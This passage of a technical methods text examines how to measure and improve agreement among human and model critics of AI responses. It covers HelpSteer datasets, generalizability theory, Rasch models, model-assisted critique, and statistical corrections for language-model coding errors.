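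The damage to critique data depends on how the developer uses the critics' reasons. One participant praised the swapped response for its clear list of steps, which it did contain. In a critique, that remark would be a true point about the response even though it falsely explains the participant's preference. Similarly, if critic C correctly calls the rice response too long, a developer can use the remark as a claim about length but can't assume that C would rate a shorter version higher. To test that, the developer could give some critics the original and others a shortened version, then compare their verdicts.

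The same caution applies to the reasons in a large preference dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators to choose between two responses and explain why. A language model then checked which of 24 factors each explanation mentioned, and the researchers grouped the factors:

| Group | Share of explanations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Related to substance | 90.1% | relevant, truthful, informative, well written, concise |
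| Stylistic | 5.9% | friendly, engaging, persuasive |
| Sycophantic | 1.4% | agrees with the user's beliefs, matches the user's style |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked. But the guidelines told annotators to put instruction-following and correctness first, so annotators knew which reasons the researchers wanted. The guidance may have changed their explanations more than their choices. The grouping also makes substance look more dominant than it was, because it counts "well written" (mentioned in 38.0% of explanations) and "concise" (19.7%) as substance, although many people would call both style.

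Some influences on annotators' choices wouldn't appear in their explanations. Annotators preferred the response labelled 2 in 41.6% of tasks and the response labelled 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the responses labelled 2. None of the 24 factors concerns order, and few annotators would mention it as a reason for their choice. Randomly swapping the order would show whether it mattered. Similarly, the developer could test whether friendliness affects choices by comparing responses that differ only in friendliness.

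### Measuring sources of variation with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses it to separate differences between students from differences between writing tasks and between markers. The markers count as a sample from a larger pool because the aim is to learn how much scores would change with other markers. For critiques, the main sources of variation are the responses, the critics, the occasions on which they write, and remaining variation that the design can't separate further.

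The method needs numbers, so someone must first score or code the text. Suppose five critics each critique the same 100 responses once, and a coder scores how serious a problem each critique alleges. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Subtract the effects of each response's average and each critic's average from the scores. The variance of what is left is the remainder, here 0.50.
2. Find the variance of the 100 responses' averages, here 0.40. Averaging over five critics leaves a fifth of the remainder, 0.10, in this figure. The responses themselves therefore account for 0.30.
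3. Find the variance of the five critics' averages, here 0.205. A hundredth of the remainder, 0.005, is still in this figure, which leaves 0.20 for differences in severity.

Absolute reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from the responses. With *n* critics per response, it is 0.30 / (0.30 + (0.20 + 0.50) / *n*). This gives 0.30 for one critic and 0.56 for three. Reaching 0.80 would take ten critics.

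*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives formulas for absolute and relative reliability. Relative reliability leaves out the 0.20 of variance due to critics, because a severe critic who scores every response doesn't change the order of the responses. Relative reliability is 0.38 for one critic and 0.64 for three. Developers usually need absolute reliability, because different critics score different responses and a severe critic can move a response across a threshold.

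The remainder of 0.50 combines lasting disagreements, such as one critic's particular dislike of long explanations, with inconsistency from day to day. One score for each combination of response and critic isn't enough to separate the two. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of essay scoring, has the same limitation. Having the same critics critique the same responses again would separate them. Suppose 0.30 of the remainder is lasting disagreement and 0.20 is inconsistency. Three critiques by the same person would then have an absolute reliability of only 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 / 3), or 0.35, compared with 0.56 for single critiques by three people. Repeat critiques are therefore useful for finding the source of the variation, but using more critics is a better way to improve the scores.

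Extra critics never remove an error that all critics share. If everyone scores every response one point too leniently, all the scores shift together and none of the components changes. If everyone is lenient only towards confident responses, the effect is worse, because the bias makes responses differ and so adds to the component for responses. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.30 comes from shared trust in confident writing, which is unrelated to how serious the problems really are:

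| Critics per response | Absolute reliability | Share of variance from the real seriousness of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With enough critics, reliability approaches 1, but a third of the variation in the scores still comes from the bias. Detecting the 0.10 requires independent evidence about the flaws, which the reliability calculation doesn't use.

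### Many-facet Rasch models

Essay markers often use a different method, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how severe each marker is and corrects for it. Linacre introduced it in 1989, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026). *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) cites a 1994 study by Engelhard that used it to examine errors in how markers scored written compositions.

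*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives a version for ratings of summaries on a five-step scale. For each pair of neighbouring ratings, it predicts the odds that a rater gives the higher one:

log(odds) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step

A criterion is something like accuracy or fluency, and a difficult one is hard to score well on. For critiques, the ratings could be verdicts. Suppose a response has a quality of 1, the criterion and step both have a difficulty of 0, and two critics with severities of −0.5 and 0.5 are deciding between "mostly helpful" and "partially helpful". The log odds of choosing "mostly helpful" are 1.5 for the lenient critic and 0.5 for the severe one, so they choose it 82% and 62% of the time, respectively.

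Once a program has estimated these quantities, it can calculate the score a response would have received from a critic of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) calls this the "fair average" in its study of essays by language learners. The fair average is useful when critics see different responses, but their assignments must overlap. If one group of critics handles all the cooking responses and another all the coding ones, nobody can tell whether the coding critics are severe or the coding responses are bad.

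The basic model also assumes that a critic's severity is constant over time and across responses, so it would misjudge a critic who becomes harsher during the day or is harsh only about long responses. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* lists both kinds of assumption as weaknesses. Large gaps between predicted and actual ratings can reveal such cases. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hate speech, explains that researchers in this tradition require the data to fit the model instead of choosing a model to fit the data. When a critic's ratings fit poorly, the developer should read the critiques, because an unexpectedly harsh verdict may come from the only critic who opened a link in the response.

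Generalizability theory is better for deciding how many critics to hire, and the Rasch model is better for correcting individual verdicts. Both require the text to be coded first, so they inherit any bias of the coders, including automatic ones. The Rasch model also measures a critic's severity only relative to the other critics, so it can't detect leniency that they all share. Correcting a score also leaves the critique unchanged. If a severe critic writes "This answer is dangerous rubbish," a fair average will raise the score, but a model trained on the text will still learn the wording.

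### What model help does to critiques

Showing critics a model's suggestions should help them find flaws they would otherwise overlook. Saunders and colleagues asked people to list flaws in short summaries, and showed some of them up to eight critiques by a model, any of which they could adopt with a click. On model-written summaries, people with this help found flaws in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for people without it.

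People made more criticisms with the model's help, which could have meant that they were accepting false ones. To check, the researchers had writers produce deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw in each. Other people found this flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without, so the number of valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. This is good evidence that help improved coverage, even with a model from 2022.

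Model assistance also made the critiques less independent. People edited only 15.3% of the model criticisms they adopted. People with help listed about 50% more criticisms in total, but they adopted about as many from the model as people without help found on their own, so they must have written only about half as many themselves. Some may have stopped searching, while others may have found flaws that were already on the model's list. The model was also trained on critiques by the same pool of people, so it may have missed some of the same flaws they did. Each summary had only one critic with help, so the experiment can't show whether two such critics would have made the same criticisms.

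Gusev's November 2026 study of peer reviews used a detector called MELD to flag reviews that a model had probably written or edited. At ICLR in 2027, two flagged reviews of the same paper had an average overlap of 27.5%, compared with 14.5% for two unflagged ones. Two criticisms matched only if the authors could answer both with one fix or one reply, and doubtful pairs stayed separate. For example, "The paper does not report the inference cost" doesn't match a complaint that running several models is costly, because the first is about a missing measurement and the second is about the design.

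That comparison is too generous to the hypothesis, because flagged reviews may be more common for papers with obvious flaws. Gusev therefore compared flagged and unflagged pairs within the same paper and tested several other explanations:

| Other explanation | Check at ICLR | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The papers differ | Compare pairs of reviews of the same paper | Flagged pairs overlap by 3.0 points more in 2024–25 and 4.5 in 2026–27 |
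| Model wording is easier to match | Have a model polish or rewrite human reviews without changing their points | Overlap rises by only 0.5 points after polishing and 0.9 after rewriting |
| The detector picks out people who make common criticisms | Flag the top-scoring 45% of reviews from before ChatGPT | No clear gap in the expected direction: −3.3 points in 2020, −1.2 in 2021–22 and 0.2 in 2023 |
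| The result depends on one detector | Use a second detector | Gaps of 2.2 and 5.4 points |
| Flagged reviews contain fewer criticisms | Compare pairs with the same numbers of criticisms | Flagged pairs still share more |

Across five journal sources, the gap within papers was 5.4 points. These checks make it unlikely that the gap is an artifact of wording or of the detector. They don't prove that using a model caused it, because reviewers who use models may differ from those who don't. MELD also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so the criticisms in a flagged review may still be the reviewer's own. Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% in 2026 to 14.5% in 2027. Some of those reviewers may have put a model's ideas in their own words, which a text detector can't identify.

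The loss of distinct criticisms was smaller than the rise in overlap suggests. Between 2026 and 2027, the number of new criticisms that a third ICLR review added fell from 6.12 to 5.46, and the number of distinct criticisms in three reviews fell from 19.9 to 19.0, or about 5%. The study didn't test whether the criticisms were correct. If model help led reviewers to agree on real problems they would otherwise have missed, some of the extra overlap is an improvement.

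Whether help is worthwhile depends mainly on how many critics there are and whether they keep looking for flaws themselves. Suppose an unaided critic finds each flaw half the time. A model finds 60% of the flaws, and every critic sees and accepts the same suggestions. The table shows the expected share of flaws found:

| | One critic | Three critics together |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 88% |
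| Help, and critics find half of what the model missed | 80% | 95% |
| Help, and critics find a fifth of what the model missed | 68% | 80% |

Showing critics a model's critique improves coverage when each response has one critic, even if that critic becomes lazier, but it can reduce coverage when there are three, because they all depend on the same list. It is probably best for critics to write their own critiques before they see the model's and then add any points they accept. This takes longer, but it gives them no reason to search less. The developer should store both versions and measure agreement on the originals, because agreement between the final versions partly measures how many critics accepted the same suggestion.

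## Language models as coders and matchers

Coding and matching by hand soon become impractical. Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare from only 82 papers, which would take one person about 550 hours at 30 seconds a pair. Researchers therefore give most of this work to language models. A developer has to validate a model before trusting its counts, and a sound validation has five steps:

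1. Write the codebook and prompt using one set of critiques, then fix the prompt and the exact model version.
2. Draw a random sample of the other critiques and have at least three people code it independently, without seeing the model's codes.
3. Run the model on the same sample.
4. Compare how well people agree with each other and how well each of them agrees with the model.
5. Count the errors in each category and in each direction.

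Both comparisons need the same items because agreement depends on how hard the items are and how common each code is. Fixing the prompt matters because a developer who keeps rewording it until the model matches the sample will get a result that doesn't hold for new critiques.

### ReviewMap

Na and Kim (2026) followed most of these steps in *ReviewMap*. They sorted peer-review comments into assessments of whether a paper supports its claims and meets scholarly standards ("Ablations don't report variance") and value judgements about whether the work matters ("The empirical gains are marginal"). Five people trained in machine learning, one of them an author, independently coded 470 comments. Two panels of three models coded the same comments. One panel used open-weight models, and the other used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model coded every comment three times, and the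 majority of those codes became the model's code. The majority of the three models' codes then became the panel's code.

Cohen's kappa averaged 0.555 between two people and 0.581 between a person and a panel. By this measure, a panel agrees with the human coders about as well as another person would. The comparison favours the models slightly, because a vote over nine runs removes some random error, whereas each person coded only once.

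Matching human agreement doesn't prove that the panels are correct, since a kappa near 0.56 leaves room for many errors. The open-weight panel's codes compare with the human majority like this:

| Human majority | Panel: assessment | Panel: value judgement | Panel: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment (406) | 373 | 32 | 1 |
| Value judgement (51) | 9 | 42 | 0 |
| Unclear (13) | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The panel matched the majority on 90% of comments, but it and the other panel each found 75 value judgements, while people found 51. Among comments on a paper's weaknesses, which are the closest to critiques of a response, people found one value judgement and the open-weight panel found 14.

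This error affects one of the main findings. The open-weight panel went on to code 17,654 comments and found no value judgement in 17% of the reviews. In the validation sample, the panel found none in 7 of 47 reviews, while people found none in 14, so the true share in the full dataset could be well above 17%. Na and Kim consider the sample too small to justify a correction, and it came from 12 separate papers rather than a random draw from the full dataset.

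Agreement among the models is a useful warning sign but a poor guarantee. When all three open-weight models gave the same code, it matched the human majority 95.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% when they were split. But 17 of that panel's 47 mismatches were unanimous, as were 23 of the other panel's 40. A developer who checked only the disputed codes would have missed all of these. (Some may be the human majority's mistakes, since nobody adjudicated them.)

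Models can make the same error because they were trained on similar text and given the same instructions. For example, Critic B's objection to the storage time begins "I would not eat leftovers". Three models might all code the objection as a matter of taste because of that wording, although B is alleging a factual error.

Na and Kim also had the models code whether each value judgement came with evidence, but no person checked these codes. The open-weight models agreed with one another at an average kappa of only 0.33, while the three runs of one of them, Gemma 4, agreed at 0.86. Repeating a single model's run would therefore have made the answer look much more settled than it was.

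### Student essays and Seq@K

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts comments on university students' essays into seven types, such as mistakes, praise and requests for more detail. Three people coded 100 comments, with kappas of 0.68 to 0.72 between pairs. A Gemini model reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human majority label.

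Matching a majority is easier than matching an individual, though. In Na and Kim's data, the open-weight panel scored 0.63 against the majority but averaged 0.57 against individuals. Almousa and colleagues picked the Gemini setup from 12 combinations of model and number of examples, using the same 100 comments that produced the 0.77, so that score is probably a little high.

They then applied the Alt-Test, which leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the other two about as well as that person does. Gemini passed for two of the three people. The result depends heavily on how much worse than a person the model is allowed to be. Only two of the 12 combinations passed overall with an allowance of 0.1, but all of them passed with 0.15, including one that matched the human majority on 55% of comments.

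The most useful check was whether human and Gemini codes led to the same conclusions about roughly 400 teachers' comments. Between first and final drafts, praise rose from 25% to 78% of comments by the human codes and from 24% to 78% by Gemini's. The comparison between stronger and weaker students is less reassuring:

| Type of comment | Coder | Stronger students | Weaker students |
|---|---|---|---|
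| Mistakes | People | 16.4% | 22.8% |
| Mistakes | Gemini | 15.3% | 16.1% |
| More detail wanted | People | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| More detail wanted | Gemini | 15.3% | 17.5% |

Almousa and colleagues count the first comparison as a success because both coders found more comments on mistakes for weaker students. But the difference is 6.4 points by the human codes and only 0.8 by Gemini's, and for requests for more detail the direction reverses. (Gemini's published percentages for weaker students add up to only 92%, so at least one may be a misprint.)

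The validation supports using Gemini to find large trends in teachers' comments, but gives little support for using it to find small differences. It also doesn't show that Gemini codes model-written comments equally well, although the study's main comparison between teachers and models depends on that. The study would also be hard to replicate, because the coder is listed as Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main text and Gemini 3 Flash in the appendix.

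In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) relied on models even for the validation. They tested whether models can solve a task within a fixed number of attempts, given feedback after each failure, and examined how often a revision addressed that feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 coded 842 revisions without seeing which model had written them or whether they had passed. It coded 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% some and 22% none.

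The researchers developed the prompt on separate tasks and froze it before coding the rest. A second model, Claude Sonnet, then recoded a sample of 165 revisions. The two models gave the same code to 80% of them, with a kappa of 0.73 overall and 0.53 on the tasks that required specialist knowledge. Every passage the coder quoted as evidence appeared in the revision.

These checks show that a related model would mostly repeat the codes and that the coder didn't invent its quotations. Yen and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't show that people would agree with the codes. Three of the models studied were also Claude models, which may share the coder's blind spots. The results of the revisions are better evidence, because revisions coded as addressing none of the feedback almost never passed. For the programming tasks, software tests rather than a model decided which revisions passed.

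### How matching errors add up

A matcher makes many more decisions than a coder, so even a low error rate can greatly inflate measured agreement. Suppose a matcher wrongly joins 5% of unrelated pairs, and a critic's point has no true match among the five points in another critique. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Two critics with five points each and nothing in common would then seem to share almost a quarter of their points, on average. If the other critique had 20 points, the chance of a false match for each point would be 64%.

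Kim and colleagues tested their matcher on 164 pairs with known answers. It found 61 of the 70 true matches, a sensitivity of 0.871, and wrongly joined 3 of the 94 unrelated pairs, or 3.2%. Nearly all pairs of criticisms from two reviews are unrelated, so even this low error rate produces many false matches. If 3.4% of pairs truly match, as the study found for two human reviewers, the matcher will correctly join 3.0% of all pairs and wrongly join 3.1%, so about half of its matches will be false.

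A developer who knows both error rates can correct the total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, from the way the measured rate arises:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-match rate × (1 − true rate)

With a true match rate of 20%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-match rate of 0.15, the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.30. Solving for the true rate gives:

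true rate = (measured rate − false-match rate) / (sensitivity − false-match rate) = (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20

The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the false-match rate were 0.10, the same measured 30% would mean a true rate of 25%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-match rate of 0.40, the denominator is 0.20, so an error of one point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by five points.

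Kim and colleagues saw only three false matches in their test, so their matcher's actual false-match rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. Their confidence intervals account for this uncertainty because the researchers redrew both error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times. The intervals can't account for error rates that differ between kinds of pairs, such as human and AI reviews.

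The correction also leaves the individual matches unchanged. It can show that a third of them are probably false, but not which ones, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to train on the points two critics share or who uses a matcher in a training reward.

### When the choice of coder changes the conclusion

Errors that fall unevenly on the groups being compared can do more harm than a larger number of random ones. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of 10,000 patients in which a coder reads medical notes to see whether a new drug causes more adverse reactions. The true effect is 1.0:

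| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more reactions to the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more reactions to the old drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder gives the result closest to the truth. Similarly, a model that codes 94% of critiques correctly could still make polite critics seem less thorough if it misses factual complaints when they are politely worded.

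Yang and Wang also used eight models to recode the data from two published studies. In a trial of a reading programme, human scores of the essays gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to the original. In a study of Russian state television, the original coders found that broadcasts linked officials more often with good economic news than with bad. Two of the eight models reversed this finding.

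The wording and layout of the task also affect how models code. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models code 3,000 tweets under 12 reasonable designs. The designs varied in whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, whether it coded offensive language and hate speech together, and whether it gave a confidence score. The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the same model used a different one. The share of tweets coded as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across models and designs. Some of the models were small or old, so current ones may vary less. Human coders' results also changed with the design, but about half as much.

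Asking models for confidence scores didn't solve the problem, because the scores better reflected whether a model would repeat its own answer than whether people would agree, and asking for them changed the codes. No simple adjustment works for every model, since showing six tweets at a time made three models label more tweets as hate speech and four label fewer.

Trying several prompts can reveal that a model's coding is unstable, but it can't replace human codes, because even a wide range of results may not include the right one. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the share of texts that a Mistral model coded as opposing abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt, while the share was 67.5% in the reference codes.

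Other evidence is more encouraging. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) repeated an earlier political study with many combinations of coding methods and statistical models, and the effects mostly kept their original direction. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion. This is compatible with the large shifts in rates, because a prompt that makes a model stricter may affect both groups in a comparison about equally. A developer should therefore worry more about the prompt when reporting how common a flaw is than when comparing two teams of critics.

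*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that models were fairly stable across prompts on tasks that depend on outside knowledge, but much less stable on interpretive tasks. Codes for tone and severity will therefore probably vary more with the prompt than codes for factual errors.

Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 hypotheses on data from 37 coding tasks. Even with the best models in their study, they reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion was unrelated to how well human coders agreed on the task, which is another reason not to treat high human agreement as justification for using a model. They also showed that cheating would be easy, because for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result.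 Choosing the model and prompt in advance, and reporting every combination tried, would make cheating harder.

### Correcting estimates with a few human codes

A developer can keep the scale of model coding and remove the bias by having people code a random sample. In prediction-powered inference, the sample shows how far the model's codes are off, and the developer adjusts the total to match. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a version of the formula:

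estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (model rate in full dataset − model rate in sample)

Suppose a model codes 30% of 10,000 critiques as alleging a factual error. In a random sample of 500, the model's rate is 31% and the human rate is 21%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 21% + (30% − 31%) = 20%. Researchers can also choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, which gives the model's codes less weight when they predict the human codes poorly. If λ = 0, the model's codes don't affect the estimate.

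If the model has the same error rates as the matcher in the 30% example, the best λ is about 0.54 and the margin of error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 500 human codes alone. Adding the model's codes for 10,000 critiques therefore reduces the margin of error about as much as adding 340 human codes would.

Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, applies a similar correction to each critique. This makes it suitable for regressions, such as testing whether longer responses attract more factual complaints. A statistical model first predicts the human code from the language model's code and other information. Then:

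adjusted code = prediction + (human code − prediction) / probability of human coding

The second term applies only to critiques that a person coded. Suppose a person codes each critique with a 10% chance, and the prediction for one critique is 0.7. If nobody codes it, its adjusted code stays at 0.7. If a person codes it as 0, its adjusted code is 0.7 − 0.7 / 0.10 = −6.3. That value makes no sense for a single critique, but this critique also represents about nine similar ones that nobody checked, and the errors cancel out on average.

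Neither method requires the model to be accurate, because a poor model only widens the margin of error. Both require the developer to choose critiques for human coding at random, with known probabilities. The probabilities can differ, so people can check more of the critiques that models disagree on, but none can be zero. If people check only disputed codes, the unanimous errors in ReviewMap will stay in the estimate. The human codes also need to come from the dataset under study. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use error rates from another dataset, but only if the rates are the same in both.

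Both methods also treat the human codes as correct, which is a strong assumption when two people agree at a kappa of 0.555. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax this assumption by adding an adjudicator, who decides the final code for a random part of the human sample. Their method uses those decisions to correct the ordinary human codes, then uses the corrected codes to correct the model's. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the adjudicated codes. The adjudicator has to see some cases on which the human coders agreed, because the coders may have made the same mistake. For tone, where there may be no right answer, the result is an estimate of what the adjudicator would have decided about every critique.

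When Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method for removing bias, false findings fell to the expected rate, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human codes and no model codes, the rate of false findings was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model codes without a correction.

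If a corrected estimate is too imprecise, having the model code more critiques does little to help. In the factual-error example, having the model code a million critiques instead of 10,000 would narrow the margin of error by less than 0.1 points. Having people code 1,000 critiques instead of 500 would narrow it from 2.7 points to 1.9.

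## Filtering, merging and keeping conflicting critiques

When critiques of the same response conflict, a developer has four main options before training:

- return a critique to its author for correction
- drop the critiques that differ most from the rest
- merge them all into one text
- keep them all, with information about who wrote each one

The right choice depends on why the critics differ, which an agreement figure can't show.

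### Finding the cause of a conflict

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide disagreement into noise, which comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from people's differing beliefs and experiences. They recommend running a small pilot and asking whether clearer instructions would settle the disagreements it produces. For critiques, it helps to split noise into three causes, because each needs a different remedy:

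| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The critic accepts the point when shown it | Add the point and keep the original critique |
| False claim | The response or an outside source contradicts the critic | Return the critique, or drop only the false point |
| Unclear instruction | Critics describe the task differently | Rewrite the instruction and collect those critiques again |
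| Difference in values | Critics agree on the facts and the task but still disagree | Keep both views and record how many critics hold each |

The developer should consider values last. Otherwise, a critic who didn't check the storage time might get credit for having a different perspective.

The three rice critics have already answered questions about one another's points, so the procedure is easy to try on them:

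| Point | Critics who raised it | Critics who accept it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| P1 wrong storage time | 2 | 3 |
| P2 no advice on quick cooling | 2 | 3 |
| P3 excess length | 2 | 3 |
| P4 condescending tone | 1 | 1 |
| P5 non-existent citation | 1 | 3 |

A rule that kept only points raised by at least two critics would remove both P4 and P5. But anyone can confirm that the cited page doesn't exist, so P5 belongs in the training data even though only C noticed it. P4 is harder to judge. A defended the explanation of refrigerators because a beginner might need it, so A and B may have had different users in mind. The developer should specify the intended user and ask A and B again. If they still disagree, their disagreement is probably about values.

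When returning a critique, the developer should ask the critic to check a particular statement without revealing what the other critics wrote. A critic who knows that everyone else disagrees may simply give in.

If the critics can't settle a factual dispute, the developer can have someone else decide, which is called adjudication. Kraus and Kroll also describe versions in which the annotators discuss each disagreement first. The adjudicator should see the response and the disputed point, but not how many critics support it, and should record a reason. Adjudication works well for the storage time, which has a right answer, but for tone it replaces three people's reactions with a fourth person's.

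Rewriting instructions can also go too far. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by their violence and concentrated on getting coders to agree. The coders did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have thought right.

### How HelpSteer3 filters critiques

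Investigating every disagreement is expensive, and Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule for HelpSteer3. They recruited over 7,000 people in more than 80 countries and had three to five of them critique each response. Critics of science and coding responses needed relevant qualifications. All critics were allowed to look up facts online but not to use language models.

Filtering was simple because each critique had to open with a verdict. For each response, the researchers kept the three critiques whose verdicts agreed most. If even those three disagreed too much, for example because one critic chose "perfectly helpful" and another "slightly helpful", they removed the response. This left 81,642 responses for training a model to write critiques.

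The researchers read some early critiques and found that outliers tended to be mistaken. Their example is one person who calls a response "slightly helpful" when four others call it "perfectly helpful". They also thought that a large difference among the remaining three usually meant someone had overlooked or misunderstood something important. They kept three critiques rather than one because people with similar verdicts may notice different problems, and because a model trained on only one critique per response might learn to produce too little variety.

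The filter compares verdicts, which are a poor guide to the points behind them. A and B both chose "partially helpful" but share only one point of four, fewer than A shares with C, who chose a different verdict. With only these three critics, the filter would keep everyone. But if two more critics also chose "partially helpful" and neither opened the link, the filter would keep three of the four who agree and drop C, the only critic to mention that the citation doesn't exist.

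In a case like the researchers' own example of an outlier, the filter could remove the only critique that found a serious flaw. Suppose a response is excellent except that its main source doesn't exist. Four critics don't open the link and write "perfectly helpful", while the fifth opens it and writes "slightly helpful". The filter deletes the fifth critique and keeps three of the four that praise the response.

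Such cases may be rare, and careless critics may well outnumber unusually careful ones. But the researchers based the filter on their reading of early critiques, not on a count of how many outliers were right. A developer could get that count by having someone check 200 randomly chosen critiques that the filter dropped. It would also be safer to ignore an outlying verdict but still check any factual claim that came with it.

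*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) applies the same kind of filter to preference labels but says that large disagreements can mean either that annotators missed something or that the task was too subjective. If someone missed something, the developer should correct the label, but if the task is subjective, deleting the labels hides a real difference between people.

HelpSteer3 has another filter. Wang and colleagues had other people edit some of the responses using the critiques and summarise their changes. A language model then compared each critique with the summary, and the researchers left out critiques whose issues the summary didn't mention. This is sensible for teaching a model to act on all the feedback it receives. However, an editor might skip a criticism because it is false, hard to fix or contradicted by another critic, and the filter doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

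Some editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they personally disliked. These tasks went back for rework, and the researchers then paired each bad edit with the good one to train a model to tell them apart. A developer could likewise keep both versions of a critique that its author has corrected.

### Why agreement rises after selection

Filtering raises measured agreement even if nobody's judgement improves. If five critics, without reading the responses, toss coins to label each one "helpful" or "not helpful", at least three will always give the same label. Keeping only three matching labels per response therefore produces perfect agreement and a kappa of 1.

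Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, reported agreement at three stages of building an earlier dataset of ratings. About 1,000 annotators in the United States took part, with at least three rating each response on five-step scales. When the first three differed by more than two steps on helpfulness, two more people rated the response. The table gives weighted kappa, with penalties that grow with the square of the distance between ratings:

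| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The rise from 0.465 to 0.706 has several causes. The researchers clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, and at least two people reviewed every annotation, which may have improved the ratings. But the researchers also kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and the annotation company removed work by people who consistently disagreed with others. The published figures don't separate the effect of better guidelines from that of selection.

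The rise in kappa from 0.706 to 0.791 came entirely from removing the samples, about 10% of the total, whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two steps. Kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and for correctness, which is very closely correlated with helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. If the annotators had become more careful, agreement should have risen on all five qualities.

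By the end, the researchers and the annotation company had excluded about half of all annotations. The 0.791 is accurate for the ratings that remained, but it isn't an estimate of how well two annotators would agree on a new response. Their agreement would probably be higher than 0.465, because the guidelines had improved, but lower than 0.706, because some of the selection had already happened when that figure was calculated.

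*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including the samples that the final filter had removed. The researchers compared each annotator's ratings of two responses to determine which the annotator preferred and by how much. Weighted kappa for these preferences was 0.389, which isn't directly comparable with the figures for helpfulness because the difference between two ratings contains the errors of both. But annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of the pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

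Selection can also make agreement look worse. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) responds to a study that found zero agreement between reviewers of top-quality grant proposals. It uses data from the full range of submissions to show that such figures need caution, because reviewers have few real differences in quality to agree about when every proposal is good. The same problem could arise in HelpSteer3's editing data, which excludes responses that most critics considered either perfect or not helpful at all. Agreement on the remaining responses would probably be lower than in the full dataset.

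### Merging critiques with a model

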